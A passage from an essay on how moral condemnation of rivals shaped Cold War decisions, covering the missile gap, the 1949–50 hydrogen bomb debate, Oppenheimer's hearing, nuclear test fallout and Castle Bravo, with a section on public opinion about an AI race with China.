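Timothy Naftali, another historian on the panel, said some American analysts argued at the time that because the Soviets "hate us", they would work day and night to build as many missiles as they could, and that nobody could prove they couldn't. These analysts turned a moral judgment into a forecast and left out the limits on what Soviet leaders could afford. Records that Russia has since opened show those leaders discussing whether apartment blocks should have a fifth or sixth floor and worrying that balconies would collapse. In late 1959,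 Nikita Khrushchev decided that the country was spending too much on its military and too little on consumers.

Kaplan added that nearly everyone in American intelligence assumed the Soviet Union wanted to be able to strike first. In the mid-1950s they had expected it to build 500 long-range bombers, partly because the same aircraft flew repeatedly over foreign observers at a 1955 air show. When CIA economists showed that Soviet factories couldn't be making so many, people decided that Moscow must be building missiles instead and kept the figure of 500. Later, CIA analysts hesitated to lower their missile estimates to a dozen or so, because such a small force could not carry out a first strike, and accepting the lower number would have meant rethinking what Moscow wanted.

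Other explanations are less psychological. The CIA review blamed Soviet secrecy, American inexperience with missiles and the shock of Sputnik. Analysts had no firm evidence that Moscow was deploying missiles, but they couldn't search most of the country, so they didn't conclude that there were none. Before 1960 the published comparisons set the number of missiles the Soviet Union *could* build against the number the United States planned to build. Khrushchev also lied, boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power.

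The differences between the agencies help separate these causes. In 1960 the Air Force's figure was four times as high as that of the Army and Navy, though there is no sign that airmen condemned communism much more strongly. The Air Force stood to get money for more bombers and missiles if the Soviet force was large. But even the lowest forecast was more than twelve times the true number, so budgets can't be the whole explanation. Thin evidence and a common belief in Soviet hostility are both plausible causes of the error the agencies shared.

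The analysts who exaggerated the Soviet ICBM force did not exaggerate the Soviet force of shorter-range missiles. The September 1961 estimate put the number of Soviet medium-range missile launchers at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of Europe. This essentially matched the agencies' earlier view, except that they now believed Soviet planners wanted more of these missiles than previously thought. If condemnation inflated the ICBM figures, it seems to have done so only where the evidence was too weak to prevent it.

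### What happened to the building plans

Soon after taking office, Kennedy tripled the rate at which the United States built Polaris missile submarines and doubled the production capacity for Minuteman, a land-based ICBM. Kahan and Long (1972) report in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* that the administration did not change its programme when the missile gap turned out to be false. In early 1961, TIME's *The Missile Gap Flap* put the planned Minuteman force at 500. By 1967, the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 launchers on Polaris submarines.

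Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said that the extra missiles were a hedge in case the Soviet Union used its factories to catch up. According to Naftali, Kennedy asked why the country had to buy so many, and the answer was political. In his 1967 *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, McNamara said that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case". He believed that Moscow was not seeking the ability to disarm the United States in a first strike, but considered Soviet intentions in a sense irrelevant because American forces had to be strong enough regardless. This security argument justified a large force without any claim about the rival's values.

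Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the time, gives condemnation a larger role. He told The Real News that officials checked whether American forces were adequate given the new estimate, but nobody asked whether those forces might be too large, or whether the two sides could agree to stop testing ICBMs. He said people assumed that "these Hitlers with nuclear weapons" would not negotiate seriously. If Ellsberg is right, the moral judgment did harm by making a possible agreement seem not worth exploring. However, he became a prominent opponent of these policies, and his belief that Moscow would have accepted such a ban is hard to test.

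The missiles also affected what Soviet leaders believed about the United States. Kahan and Long describe growing fears in Moscow that Washington was planning for a first strike, and the Soviet defence minister accused it of "preparing a surprise nuclear attack". Kahan and Long think Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 mainly to correct the imbalance quickly. Each side had armed itself partly because it believed the other planned to strike first.

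### What psychologists have measured

The American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner noticed this kind of symmetry when he travelled through the Soviet Union in 1960, speaking Russian with people he met. In *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations* (1961), he reported that they described the United States much as Americans described the Soviet Union, as an aggressor that deceived its own people and could not be trusted. His evidence came from conversations with whoever would talk to him, so it has no proper sample or effect size. The similarity also does not prove that both views are equally false, since one country may be right to call the other an aggressor.

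Stuart Oskamp tested part of the idea more directly in 1965 by asking American college students to judge actions that both the American and Soviet governments had taken, such as setting up missile bases near the other's borders. The students rated the same kinds of action more favourably when the United States was responsible. This is good evidence of a double standard in how the students judged behaviour, but weaker evidence about forecasting, because a person can condemn Soviet missile bases more than American ones and still count both correctly.

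In five studies of 661 American Democrats and Republicans, 995 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians, Adam Waytz, Liane Young and Jeremy Ginges (2014) found that participants tended to attribute their own side's aggression to love for its own members and the other side's to hatred of its enemies. Israelis who showed more of this bias also tended to believe that the conflict could not be resolved and to be less willing to negotiate. This is close to what Ellsberg described. But the bias shrank when the researchers offered Americans money for accurate answers about the opposing party, so people may be able to set it aside when accuracy matters to them.

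Psychologists have also studied whether people who feel virtuous allow themselves to behave worse, an effect called moral licensing. It might lead a side that is sure of its own goodness to excuse its own risks. Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg (2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, which is fairly small and may still be an overestimate. In 2014, Blanken and colleagues failed three times to replicate a well-known experiment in which people who wrote flatteringly about themselves then gave less to charity. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott (2019) corrected the wider literature for journals' tendency to favor positive results, one method reduced the effect to 0.18 and another to about zero.

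Bronfenbrenner, Oskamp, and Waytz and colleagues provide evidence about attitudes and willingness to negotiate, not about safety decisions. The licensing studies measure behaviour, but mostly small choices such as donations, and none involves an engineer deciding whether to approve a dangerous test. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants chose between safe and unsafe steps, but the researchers never described any opponent as wicked. A direct test would change only what players hear about the rival's character, then measure what they expect the rival to do and how much safety they give up.

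### Opinion about a race with China

Surveys on AI come closer to a real policy choice, and they show that Americans care about the contest with China. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 per cent of 2,000 people surveyed in 2025 rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and that the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that highly. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults by the Pew Research Center (2026), only 22 per cent said that American leadership was not too important or not at all important.

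RAND found that people who knew more about AI put more weight on American leadership but were neither more nor less worried about China taking the lead. RAND infers that the worry comes from general views about competition with China rather than from fears about AI in particular. This fits the idea that people bring an existing judgment of a rival to a technology they know little about, although the finding is a correlation and the public may have sound reasons for its general view.

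Concern about China does not seem to produce majority support for dropping AI rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most American voters would choose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, though they were more opposed than other voters. The firm's March 2025 survey of 2,299 voters had found a similar majority even if American companies became less competitive globally. The advocacy group America's New Majority Project found that the threat of China taking the lead can soften support for restrictions, though only a minority wanted rapid development.

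These polls show how people answer when a question states the trade-off. Testing whether talk of a race changes their minds requires giving different descriptions to randomly chosen groups. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports an early experiment of this kind, from a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans. Respondents read different arguments about an AI arms race with China. Most made no clear difference, but one reduced support for investing in military AI. The experiment measured support for military investment and cooperation, so it gives only indirect evidence about safety rules.

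Two more recent experiments each cover part of the question. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between policy proposals with randomly varied features, and they preferred proposals that strengthened safety to those that strengthened innovation. The experiment did not vary whether respondents heard about a race. *US-China tech decoupling increases willingness to share personal data in China* reports an online experiment that reminded some internet users in China of the AI competition with the United States or of American sanctions on Chinese technology firms. The reminders made them more willing to share personal data with private companies. Privacy is a different safeguard from AI safety, but the result is evidence that thinking about a foreign rival can lead people to give up some protection.

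Distrust can also increase support for agreements. In the small groups of Americans used to test arguments for Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Their low opinion of China made them want reciprocal rather than unilateral restraint, which is a reasonable response to a rival that might cheat.

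Such people need an accurate forecast of the rival's behaviour. The Center for American Progress reports that in September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in AI development because "the Chinese won't pause". Rendall and colleagues, however, quote a researcher who attributes the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence almost entirely to people associated with the United States. Evidence about China's laboratories and policies has to settle that disagreement, as photographs settled the one about Soviet missiles.

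### Underestimating a hostile rival

Officials can also underestimate a regime they despise. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. That summer the CIA still thought that mid-1950 was the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 the most likely. General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the Manhattan Project, had expected the Soviets to need up to twenty years.

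American officials had misjudged how much uranium the Soviet Union could obtain and how well its industry could build an atomic bomb. They also did not yet know how much the physicist Klaus Fuchs had told the Soviets about the American design. Inexperience was part of the problem, as it would be with missiles, because scientific intelligence was a young field, which Houghton traces to the Second World War and the atomic bomb.

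By 1949 American leaders judged Stalin harshly, and he had just ended an eleven-month blockade of West Berlin, but their judgment did not protect them from complacency and may even have contributed to it. People who believe that tyranny and central planning ruin science will expect a tyrant's engineers to be slow, however determined the tyrant is. Condemnation could therefore lead an analyst to exaggerate a rival's intentions while underrating its skill, and the final estimate could be too high or too low.

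The missile forecasts later went wrong in the other direction. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared American predictions from the 1960s with the ICBM force that the Soviet Union went on to build, and showed that the predictions had usually been too low. The Soviet Union had the same political system as in the missile-gap years, so a constant dislike of communism can't by itself explain why the forecasts were first far too high and then too low. Analysts may have overcorrected because their recent exaggerations had embarrassed them.

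Kennedy said of the missile numbers that if the country had to err, he wanted it to "err on the side of security". This makes sense when overestimating a rival costs only money and underestimating it could leave the country undefended. But overestimating a rival can be the worse mistake when haste can itself cause the disaster. In the illustration, with the rival's success again valued at 0.4, mistaking a hasty rival for a careful one lowers a government's expected value by 0.024, while mistaking a careful rival for a hasty one lowers it by 0.032.

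## The hydrogen bomb decision of 1949 and 1950

Five months after the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, the United States decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon. Officials on both sides of the argument left unusually full records of their reasons. On 23 September, the day President Truman announced the Soviet test, the under secretary of state told the Cabinet that the country was "in a straight race with the Russians", according to *In Any Light*, a history of the scientists' part in the decision (Galison and Bernstein, 1989).

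Some officials and physicists wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. The Super would use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Deuterium was cheap, and adding more of it would make the explosion larger, so the only limit on the bomb's power would be what a plane or ship could carry. Physicists had studied the idea since 1942 without finding a design that worked.

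On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that ran the nuclear programme, urged his colleagues to pursue the hydrogen bomb with an effort comparable to the wartime atomic project. The physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez warned Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. They pointed out that a leading Soviet physicist was an expert on light elements and that the Soviet Union had every incentive to build the bomb. The AEC sought advice from its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists and engineers chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos.

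### The committee's report

Eight of the nine members met in Washington at the end of October. Their report, *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb* (1949), recommended more work on atomic bombs for battlefield use and supported the "booster", an atomic bomb made more efficient by a little fusion fuel. The members gave the Super a better than even chance of working within five years, but they thought that using it would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. All eight hoped that nobody would develop it and agreed that an all-out American effort would be wrong at that time.

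They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unqualified, unilateral commitment not to build the bomb. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and that giving it up would set an example by limiting "the totality of war". They answered the security argument by saying that an American programme would not deter a Soviet one, and that if the Soviets ever used a hydrogen bomb, the large American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return.

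The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used harsher language but proposed a more cautious policy. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and said that nothing could justify using it, because people have human dignity even if they live in an enemy country. By this reasoning, however bad the Soviet government was, massacring its subjects would still be wrong. Fermi and Rabi wanted Truman to declare the programme wrong and invite other nations to join a pledge not to build such weapons, a proposal closer to reciprocal restraint.

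The pledge Fermi and Rabi proposed did not require inspectors. The committee had found that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and Fermi and Rabi thought it highly probable that the United States could detect such a test from a distance. This verification would have been limited, because it could expose a country that had secretly developed a working bomb only late in the process, but the United States could still retaliate with its atomic bombs.

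Galison and Bernstein find that neither the majority nor the minority explained why the other was wrong. The majority implied that the United States would be safe without the bomb even if the Soviets had it, while Fermi and Rabi, the minority, implied that a Soviet bomb would change matters. The committee had supported slow work on the Super since 1947. Nine days before signing the majority statement, Oppenheimer had written that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon". He later credited Conant's firm stand with changing his mind.

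### The case for building it

The AEC's commissioners also split. Chairman David Lilienthal and two colleagues opposed development in a memorandum to Truman, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international controls and go ahead with the bomb if that failed. Dean objected that a public renunciation would give the Soviet Union "a potential monopoly".

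In a letter to Truman on 21 November, McMahon (1949) accused the committee of inconsistency for describing the Super as uniquely terrible but no more useful than existing bombs. By his figures, one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles would do the work of about 143 atomic bombs. Lee DuBridge, a member of the committee, replied in December that about 30 atomic bombs could do the same job against any realistic target, and that each Super would use up the materials for eight atomic bombs. McMahon had found a weakness in the committee's case, but a bomb can add little military value and still be morally worse if only large cities are big enough targets for it.

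Strauss sent his own letter four days later. The memorandum attached to Strauss's *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) listed eight premises, and only the third, about the "government of atheists", concerned Soviet values. He supported it with George Washington's warning that national morality cannot survive without religion. The others covered topics such as Soviet technical skill, the roughly two years that development might take, and a traditional American policy of being at least as well armed as any other country.

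The main premises on each side were these:

| Source | Premise | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Committee majority | Using the bomb would mean slaughtering a vast number of civilians | Moral |
| Committee majority | Atomic bombs are enough to answer a Soviet attack | Security |
| Committee majority | American work on the bomb will not deter Soviet work | Security |
| Committee majority | Renunciation would help to limit war by example | Moral, with a forecast |
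| Fermi and Rabi | The dignity of people in enemy countries rules out using the bomb | Moral |
| Fermi and Rabi | The United States could probably detect a Soviet test | Security |
| Strauss | Both countries can probably build the bomb | Security |
| Strauss | Atheists are unlikely to give it up on moral grounds | Moral, used as a forecast |
| Strauss | American renunciation could leave Moscow as the only owner | Security |
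| McMahon | One huge explosion is no worse than many small ones that do equal damage | Moral |
| McMahon | The bomb could decide a war | Security |
| McMahon | A "paper pledge" without inspection offers no protection | Security |
| McMahon | Offering to trade the bomb for enforceable controls preserves America's moral position | Moral |

Like his opponents, McMahon made moral arguments. He shared the committee's horror of the bomb, agreed that arms races lead to war, and wanted Truman to use a speech at the United Nations to turn that horror into pressure on the Kremlin. He thought a country would lose its moral standing if it refused a fair system of control. This standard concerned conduct and would have applied to the United States too.

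### Truman's decision

On 23 November 1949, General Omar Bradley wrote on behalf of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, that military considerations "decisively outweigh" the possible social, psychological and moral objections. He added that the United States would not prevent others from developing the bomb by renouncing it. In January 1950 the Chiefs wrote that it was "folly" to argue about whether one weapon was more immoral than another. They argued that war itself was immoral and that the blame belonged to whichever nation started it.

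Truman had appointed Lilienthal, Defence Secretary Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson to advise him. Johnson supported the bomb and Lilienthal opposed it, so Acheson's opinion was crucial. An associate recalled that Acheson, after talking to Oppenheimer, asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. On 31 January the three men recommended going ahead, Lilienthal reluctantly, and Truman agreed in a seven-minute meeting. According to a later account by Acheson's aide Gordon Arneson, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb and, when told they could, said there was no choice.

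In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) told the public he had a duty to see that the country could defend itself against "any possible aggressor". He said the AEC would continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The New York Review of Books notes that this wording was low-key and that a secret order in March called for an all-out effort.

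Congress had been pressing for the bomb, and Acheson was already under attack for "losing" China to the communists. A poll taken around the time of the announcement found 73 per cent in favour of the bomb and 18 per cent against, but about half of those asked would have preferred to try for an agreement with Moscow before deciding. Several of the bomb's opponents thought they had lost because the debate was secret. The poll suggests that an open debate might have helped Fermi and Rabi's proposal, though probably not the majority's.

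### Did the moral claim decide anything?

Fear of a Soviet monopoly would probably have been enough without Strauss's premise about atheists. When Strauss tried to win over a fellow commissioner, the physicist Henry Smyth, he gave him three written questions, none of which mentioned atheism. He asked whether the Soviets could build a Super, whether they might try, and whether, if so, the United States could afford not to have one. Smyth answered yes to the first two and "I don't know" to the third, then asked whether the country could afford the international situation it had helped to create. He already accepted the forecast that the premise about atheists was meant to support, so the two men disagreed over the third question.

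Strauss's religious feeling was probably sincere. In Strauss and Hess's *Oral History Interview with Admiral Lewis L. Strauss* (1971), he called himself an observant and believing Jew. But in the same interview, he explained his position in the dispute by saying that the Russians had learned to build a nuclear bomb and the United States needed a better one.

The timing also supports the security argument. The Soviet government was just as communist and atheist in early 1949, when the AEC was content to work towards a Super by about 1958. Its power grew in August, and in the race model that alone can raise enmity.

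Washington's calm about the British bomb suggests that some judgment of the rival was still necessary. It could have been simply that Moscow was hostile and might exploit its advantage. Acheson's remark about paranoia was a judgment of this kind, because a frightened government may suspect a trap in any concession, whether or not its ideals are worse than its rival's.

Moral claims probably did more to answer the committee's objections than to create the demand for the bomb. The Chiefs' position that the aggressor bears the guilt let Americans treat the bomb as acceptable in their own hands, provided they assumed they would never start the war. Moral distrust may also have helped rule out a pledge. Karl Compton, a physicist who chaired the Pentagon's research board, told Truman that the Soviets could not be trusted and that the bomb was needed to protect "the type of civilization we value".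 However, the United States had insisted on inspection in its proposals since 1946, and concern about cheating is a reasonable basis for inspecting even a government with decent values.

Hans Bethe, another physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, replied to the argument from civilisation in April 1950 in *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, 1950). He agreed that it would be better to lose one's life than one's liberty, but denied that this was the choice. He thought a war fought with hydrogen bombs would destroy the liberties and values that Americans meant to defend, along with many lives. This objection concerns a war in which both sides use the bomb, and it has less force against keeping the bomb to deter a Soviet attack, one of the uses the Joint Chiefs had in mind.

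### Free and slave societies

The strongest official statement of moral-superiority framing came after the decision. On 31 January Truman had also ordered a review of American strategy, which produced the National Security Council's *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security (NSC 68)* in April. NSC 68 described a conflict between freedom under law and "slavery under the grim oligarchy of the Kremlin", and said that no other value system was as completely irreconcilable with America's as the Soviet one.

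NSC-68 came after the decision and so cannot have caused it, but it shows how officials later justified a much wider military build-up. It argued from the contrast between American and Soviet values that a free society could use almost any measure, violent or not, without damaging its integrity, so long as the measure served to frustrate the Kremlin's design and was not so excessive that it turned ordinary people into enemies. The last condition resembles Fermi and Rabi's concern for the inhabitants of an enemy country, but NSC-68 treated it as a limit on method rather than a reason to renounce a weapon.

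The paper also made a security case that did not depend on the contrast between freedom and slavery. It warned that the risk of Soviet pressure or attack would rise sharply if the Soviet Union got the hydrogen bomb first.

### What waiting would have cost

Herbert York, the physicist who first directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, asked in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He began with the tests that took place. The table gives later figures for the two Soviet yields, which York could only estimate.

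| Date | Country and test | Type | Approximate yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | United States, Mike | Hydrogen bomb design, too cumbersome for use as a weapon | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States, King | All-fission atomic bomb | 0.5 megatons |
| August 1953 | Soviet Union, Joe 4 | Bomb with a limited amount of fusion | 0.4 megatons |
| March 1954 | United States, Bravo | Hydrogen bomb, easily adapted for aircraft | 15 megatons |
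| November 1955 | Soviet Union, first true "superbomb" | Hydrogen bomb dropped from an aircraft | 1.6 megatons |

Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam invented the key design behind the American tests Mike and Bravo, which let a small atomic explosion ignite an almost unlimited amount of fusion fuel. The Soviet test Joe 4 did not use this design, but many people counted Joe 4 as a full hydrogen bomb and concluded that the Soviets were only about ten months behind. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, puts the gap between comparable designs at three years.

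York assumed that the Soviets would have ignored American restraint. In both of his main scenarios, the United States keeps improving its atomic bombs but starts a crash programme for the Super only in response to the Joe 4 test of August 1953. If that programme had taken as long as the real one, the United States would have had a hydrogen bomb by April 1956. York thought September 1955 was possible, because computers had improved and physicists would have learned something about fusion from the booster work.

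In York's worst plausible case, the Soviets still test their bomb in November 1955, and the two countries get the bomb within months of each other. In the case he considered most probable, the Soviets do not test until 1957 or 1958, because they never learn from the Mike test that a much better design exists. York concluded that the delay would not have upset the nuclear balance, because building a large force after a test takes years and the United States had greater production capacity, many atomic bombs, and the half-megaton King design as a substitute.

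Some evidence supports York's point about Mike. A month after the test, Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the Soviet nuclear programme, ordered his scientists to make every effort to finish their own device. York also speculated that fallout from Mike may have given the Soviets useful clues to its design. The Soviets had other sources of ideas. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (1990) recounts that the spy Klaus Fuchs attended a secret conference on the Super at Los Alamos in 1946.

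York may have been too confident about how quickly the United States could catch up. Teller and Ulam found their design during calculations for a 1951 test that was a response to the first Soviet atomic bomb. They might have found it later in a slower programme. Joe 4 was also a more serious weapon than it is often thought to be. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, point out that an aircraft could carry it and that it was 20 times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. King still roughly matched it, so York's claim about military strength still holds. He said less about how voters and allies might have reacted to a Soviet lead, even a brief and militarily unimportant one.

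### Sakharov on Stalin

York also thought a better outcome was possible, though much less likely than not. If restraint had delayed the bomb long enough, Eisenhower and Khrushchev might have come to power and agreed on limits. The memoirs of Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident, suggest that Stalin would not have followed an American example. EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov* quotes his view that Soviet leaders would have seen an American halt as either a cunning trick or a sign of stupidity, and in either case would have carried on and tried to exploit it.

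Sakharov knew the Soviet weapons programme from the inside, and by then he had no reason to flatter Stalin or the American arms industry. But he was not part of Stalin's circle in 1950, so this was an informed judgment rather than a report of what Stalin had decided. Other evidence is consistent with his judgment. Goncharov, a Soviet weapons physicist who wrote a history of the programme, describes a September 1945 memorandum that proposed using an atomic bomb to fuse light nuclei. A Soviet theoretical group had been working on a hydrogen bomb since 1948.

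This is strong evidence against relying on example alone, as the committee majority did. It weakens York's argument less, because he had already assumed that Moscow would cheat or ignore the gesture. It also does not show what would have happened to Fermi and Rabi's pledge. Stalin could have signed and continued his research, but a test would have exposed him, and the United States could then have resumed work with a better claim to the world's support. In 1952 a State Department panel under Oppenheimer reconsidered this possibility and urged the government not to hold the first hydrogen bomb test, but the test, called Mike, went ahead that autumn.

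### Oppenheimer's hearing

In 1949 opposing the Super was a legitimate part of the committee's job, but four years later it was among the charges against Oppenheimer. In November 1953 William Borden, McMahon's former chief of staff, told the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. The AEC, by then chaired by Strauss, suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance and sent him the charges.

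Most of the charges against Oppenheimer concerned his communist friends and relatives, and his false statements to security officers about a wartime attempt to obtain secrets for the Soviet Union. But one was that he had strongly opposed the hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds, and had continued to do so after Truman's decision. This made a policy disagreement part of the evidence about whether he was a security risk. Opponents also suspected him of exaggerating the technical problems to hide an ethical objection. York rejected this, noting that the 1949 report had openly given the bomb a better than even chance of success.

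At Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing, Teller said he believed Oppenheimer was loyal, but would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better and trusted more. The hearing board also found Oppenheimer loyal but voted 2 to 1 against restoring his clearance, and the majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The AEC upheld the result 4 to 1, with Smyth dissenting. Its majority said Oppenheimer had been entitled to his opinion on the bomb and based its decision on his character and associations.

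That explanation is partly believable, since the government did not bring similar cases against Conant, Fermi or Rabi, who had opposed the bomb just as openly but whose pasts did not make them as vulnerable as Oppenheimer. Yet because the charges included his advice, other scientists could see that a losing argument for restraint might later count against them. Officials described the contest as freedom against slavery, which made it easy to suspect that anyone who wanted to withhold a weapon from the free side was helping the other. It is hard to know how many advisers kept quiet as a result, because people seldom record advice they withhold.

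The quarrel continued in print in 1954, when a popular history of the bomb drew on Oppenheimer's critics. Bethe wrote a reply saying that its informants held extreme views, which appeared only in 1982, in Los Alamos Science. The Department of Energy cancelled the decision against Oppenheimer in 2022. Engelsberg Ideas' *Sakharov and Oppenheimer* quotes the department's finding that the process had been unfair and that later evidence had only further confirmed his loyalty.

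## Nuclear testing: fallout, secrecy and the test ban

Most early nuclear tests took place in the open air, and their radioactive dust, known as fallout, came down on people who lived downwind, including the testing countries' own citizens. American officials told Americans living downwind that they were helping to defend the free world.

### The neighbours of the Nevada Test Site

Between January 1951 and January 1955, the Atomic Energy Commission exploded 31 atomic devices in the Nevada desert. Early in 1955 it published a booklet for people living nearby, *Atomic Test Effects in the Nevada Test Site Region*. In an opening message, the test manager called them "active participants" in the nation's test programme and thanked them for accepting inconvenience or risk "without fuss, without alarm, and without panic". The manager wrote that free people no longer had an atomic monopoly and that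 the Nevada tests helped to "buy" precious time.

As precautions, the AEC planned to put some bombs on 500-foot towers so that the fireball would suck up less earth, tightened its rules about wind, and arranged for health officials to monitor nearby towns. But it assured readers that nobody outside the site had been hurt and advised them "not to be worried about fall-out". Nobody could yet have known whether people had been harmed, because cancers caused by radiation can take decades to appear. In 1997 the National Cancer Institute published a reconstruction of the doses of radioactive iodine. The central estimate based on those doses was about 49,000 extra thyroid cancers across the United States, with a range from 11,300 to 212,000, though most thyroid cancers are treatable.

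The transcript of the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 1062* (1955) shows that the commissioners spoke more bluntly in private. On 23 February they discussed a letter from Senator Clinton Anderson, chair of the congressional committee on atomic energy. Anderson did not want to take real risks with public health, but wondered whether the site was still practical for larger bombs. One weather scientist had said that only about one day in 25 would meet all the safety rules.

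Commissioner Willard Libby said people had "got to learn to live with the facts of life", including fallout. Lewis Strauss, who had pressed for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and now chaired the AEC, answered that this was all right "if you don't live next door to it". The general manager added, "Or live under it." Strauss also remarked that the testers "apparently always plaster" the town of St. George, Utah. He would have preferred to ship the two largest bombs to the Pacific, which might take 60 to 90 days, but Libby thought that moving the tests there would set the weapons programme back a lot. Commissioner Thomas Murray insisted that nothing must interfere with the series.

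Nobody in this discussion mentioned the Soviet Union or the free world. The commissioners talked about delays, weather and public anger. They may have taken the rivalry for granted, and part of the conversation was off the record. Still, the AEC appealed to freedom when it addressed the residents, while the surviving record of officials weighing the residents' safety contains no such appeal. Murray's position was also less simple than it sounds, because the following week he told the agency's scientific advisers that he intended to write to the President about a moratorium on tests, according to other AEC minutes.

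### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it governed as a trustee of the United Nations. Planners expected about 6 megatons and got 15, a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). The full explanation for the larger explosion remains classified, but physicists usually attribute it to lithium-7, a form of lithium in the bomb's fuel that the designers had expected to contribute almost nothing.

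Because the bomb exploded on a reef, it lifted a huge amount of pulverised coral, which fell on 236 islanders, 28 American servicemen and the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. Officials had some warning. *The Bravo Accident* reports that at midnight before the test they downgraded the weather outlook to unfavourable and ordered their own ships 50 miles further out to sea.

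The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) did not plan to volunteer the news. On 5 March, Salisbury circulated draft wording for use only if reporters asked (*Draft AEC-DOD Statement*, 1954). Six days later the commissioners considered an announcement about the evacuated islanders. The AEC's *Meeting No. 966* (1954) records "extensive discussion" but none of the arguments. The announcement, reproduced in a Test Services Unit memorandum, *Press Release* (1954), described "routine atomic tests" and a precautionary evacuation "according to plan". It acknowledged that the evacuees had been "unexpectedly exposed to some radioactivity", but continued, "There were no burns. All were reported well." It also stated that they would go home once the tests were over. The memorandum warned everyone in the operation not to add anything in letters or conversations.

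The claim about burns may have been true that day, since such burns take one or two weeks to appear, according to the AEC's Nevada booklet. The account Strauss gave on 31 March in *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss* (1954) is harder to defend. The table compares it with later evidence, mostly from the National Security Archive.

| Subject | Strauss, 31 March 1954 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the explosion | About double the estimate | Two and a half times the estimate |
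| The fishing boat | Well within the danger area | 14 miles outside it |
| Evacuation of the islanders | Prompt | Two days after the test for Rongelap and Utirik |
| The islanders' health | "Well and happy" | 74 people from Rongelap had radiation burns |
| The fishermen's skin sores | Probably chemical | The crew had received about 290 roentgens, over 70 times the limit for AEC staff |

One of the fishermen, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September.

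Strauss defended the tests mainly with the security argument he had made for building the hydrogen bomb. Condemnation of communism had a clearer effect on how officials treated complaints. Some officials suspected secret communist involvement in the *Lucky Dragon* affair. The American embassy in Tokyo asked whether the crew or their relatives had communist connections, but the Japanese Foreign Ministry found none.

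In April the Marshall Islanders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests or at least make them safer. American officials called the suggestions "eminently reasonable", but said that the tests served "general peace and security". The islanders could not vote in the United States, whose freedom the bomb was meant to protect. The AEC's medical advisers, the ACBM, later approved the return of the Rongelap people to their atoll. They thought it unrealistic to limit the islanders' further exposure because their past exposure was already so high, but worried that letting them receive more radiation than "our own people" might attract criticism.

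India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to all testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rejected the idea within weeks. They believed that the United States was ahead and that Moscow could catch up by breaking a moratorium.

### The Green Run and the radiation experiments

In 1994 President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate what the government had secretly done to its own people. The committee identified nearly 4,000 experiments between 1944 and 1974 and several hundred deliberate releases of radiation, according to its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*.

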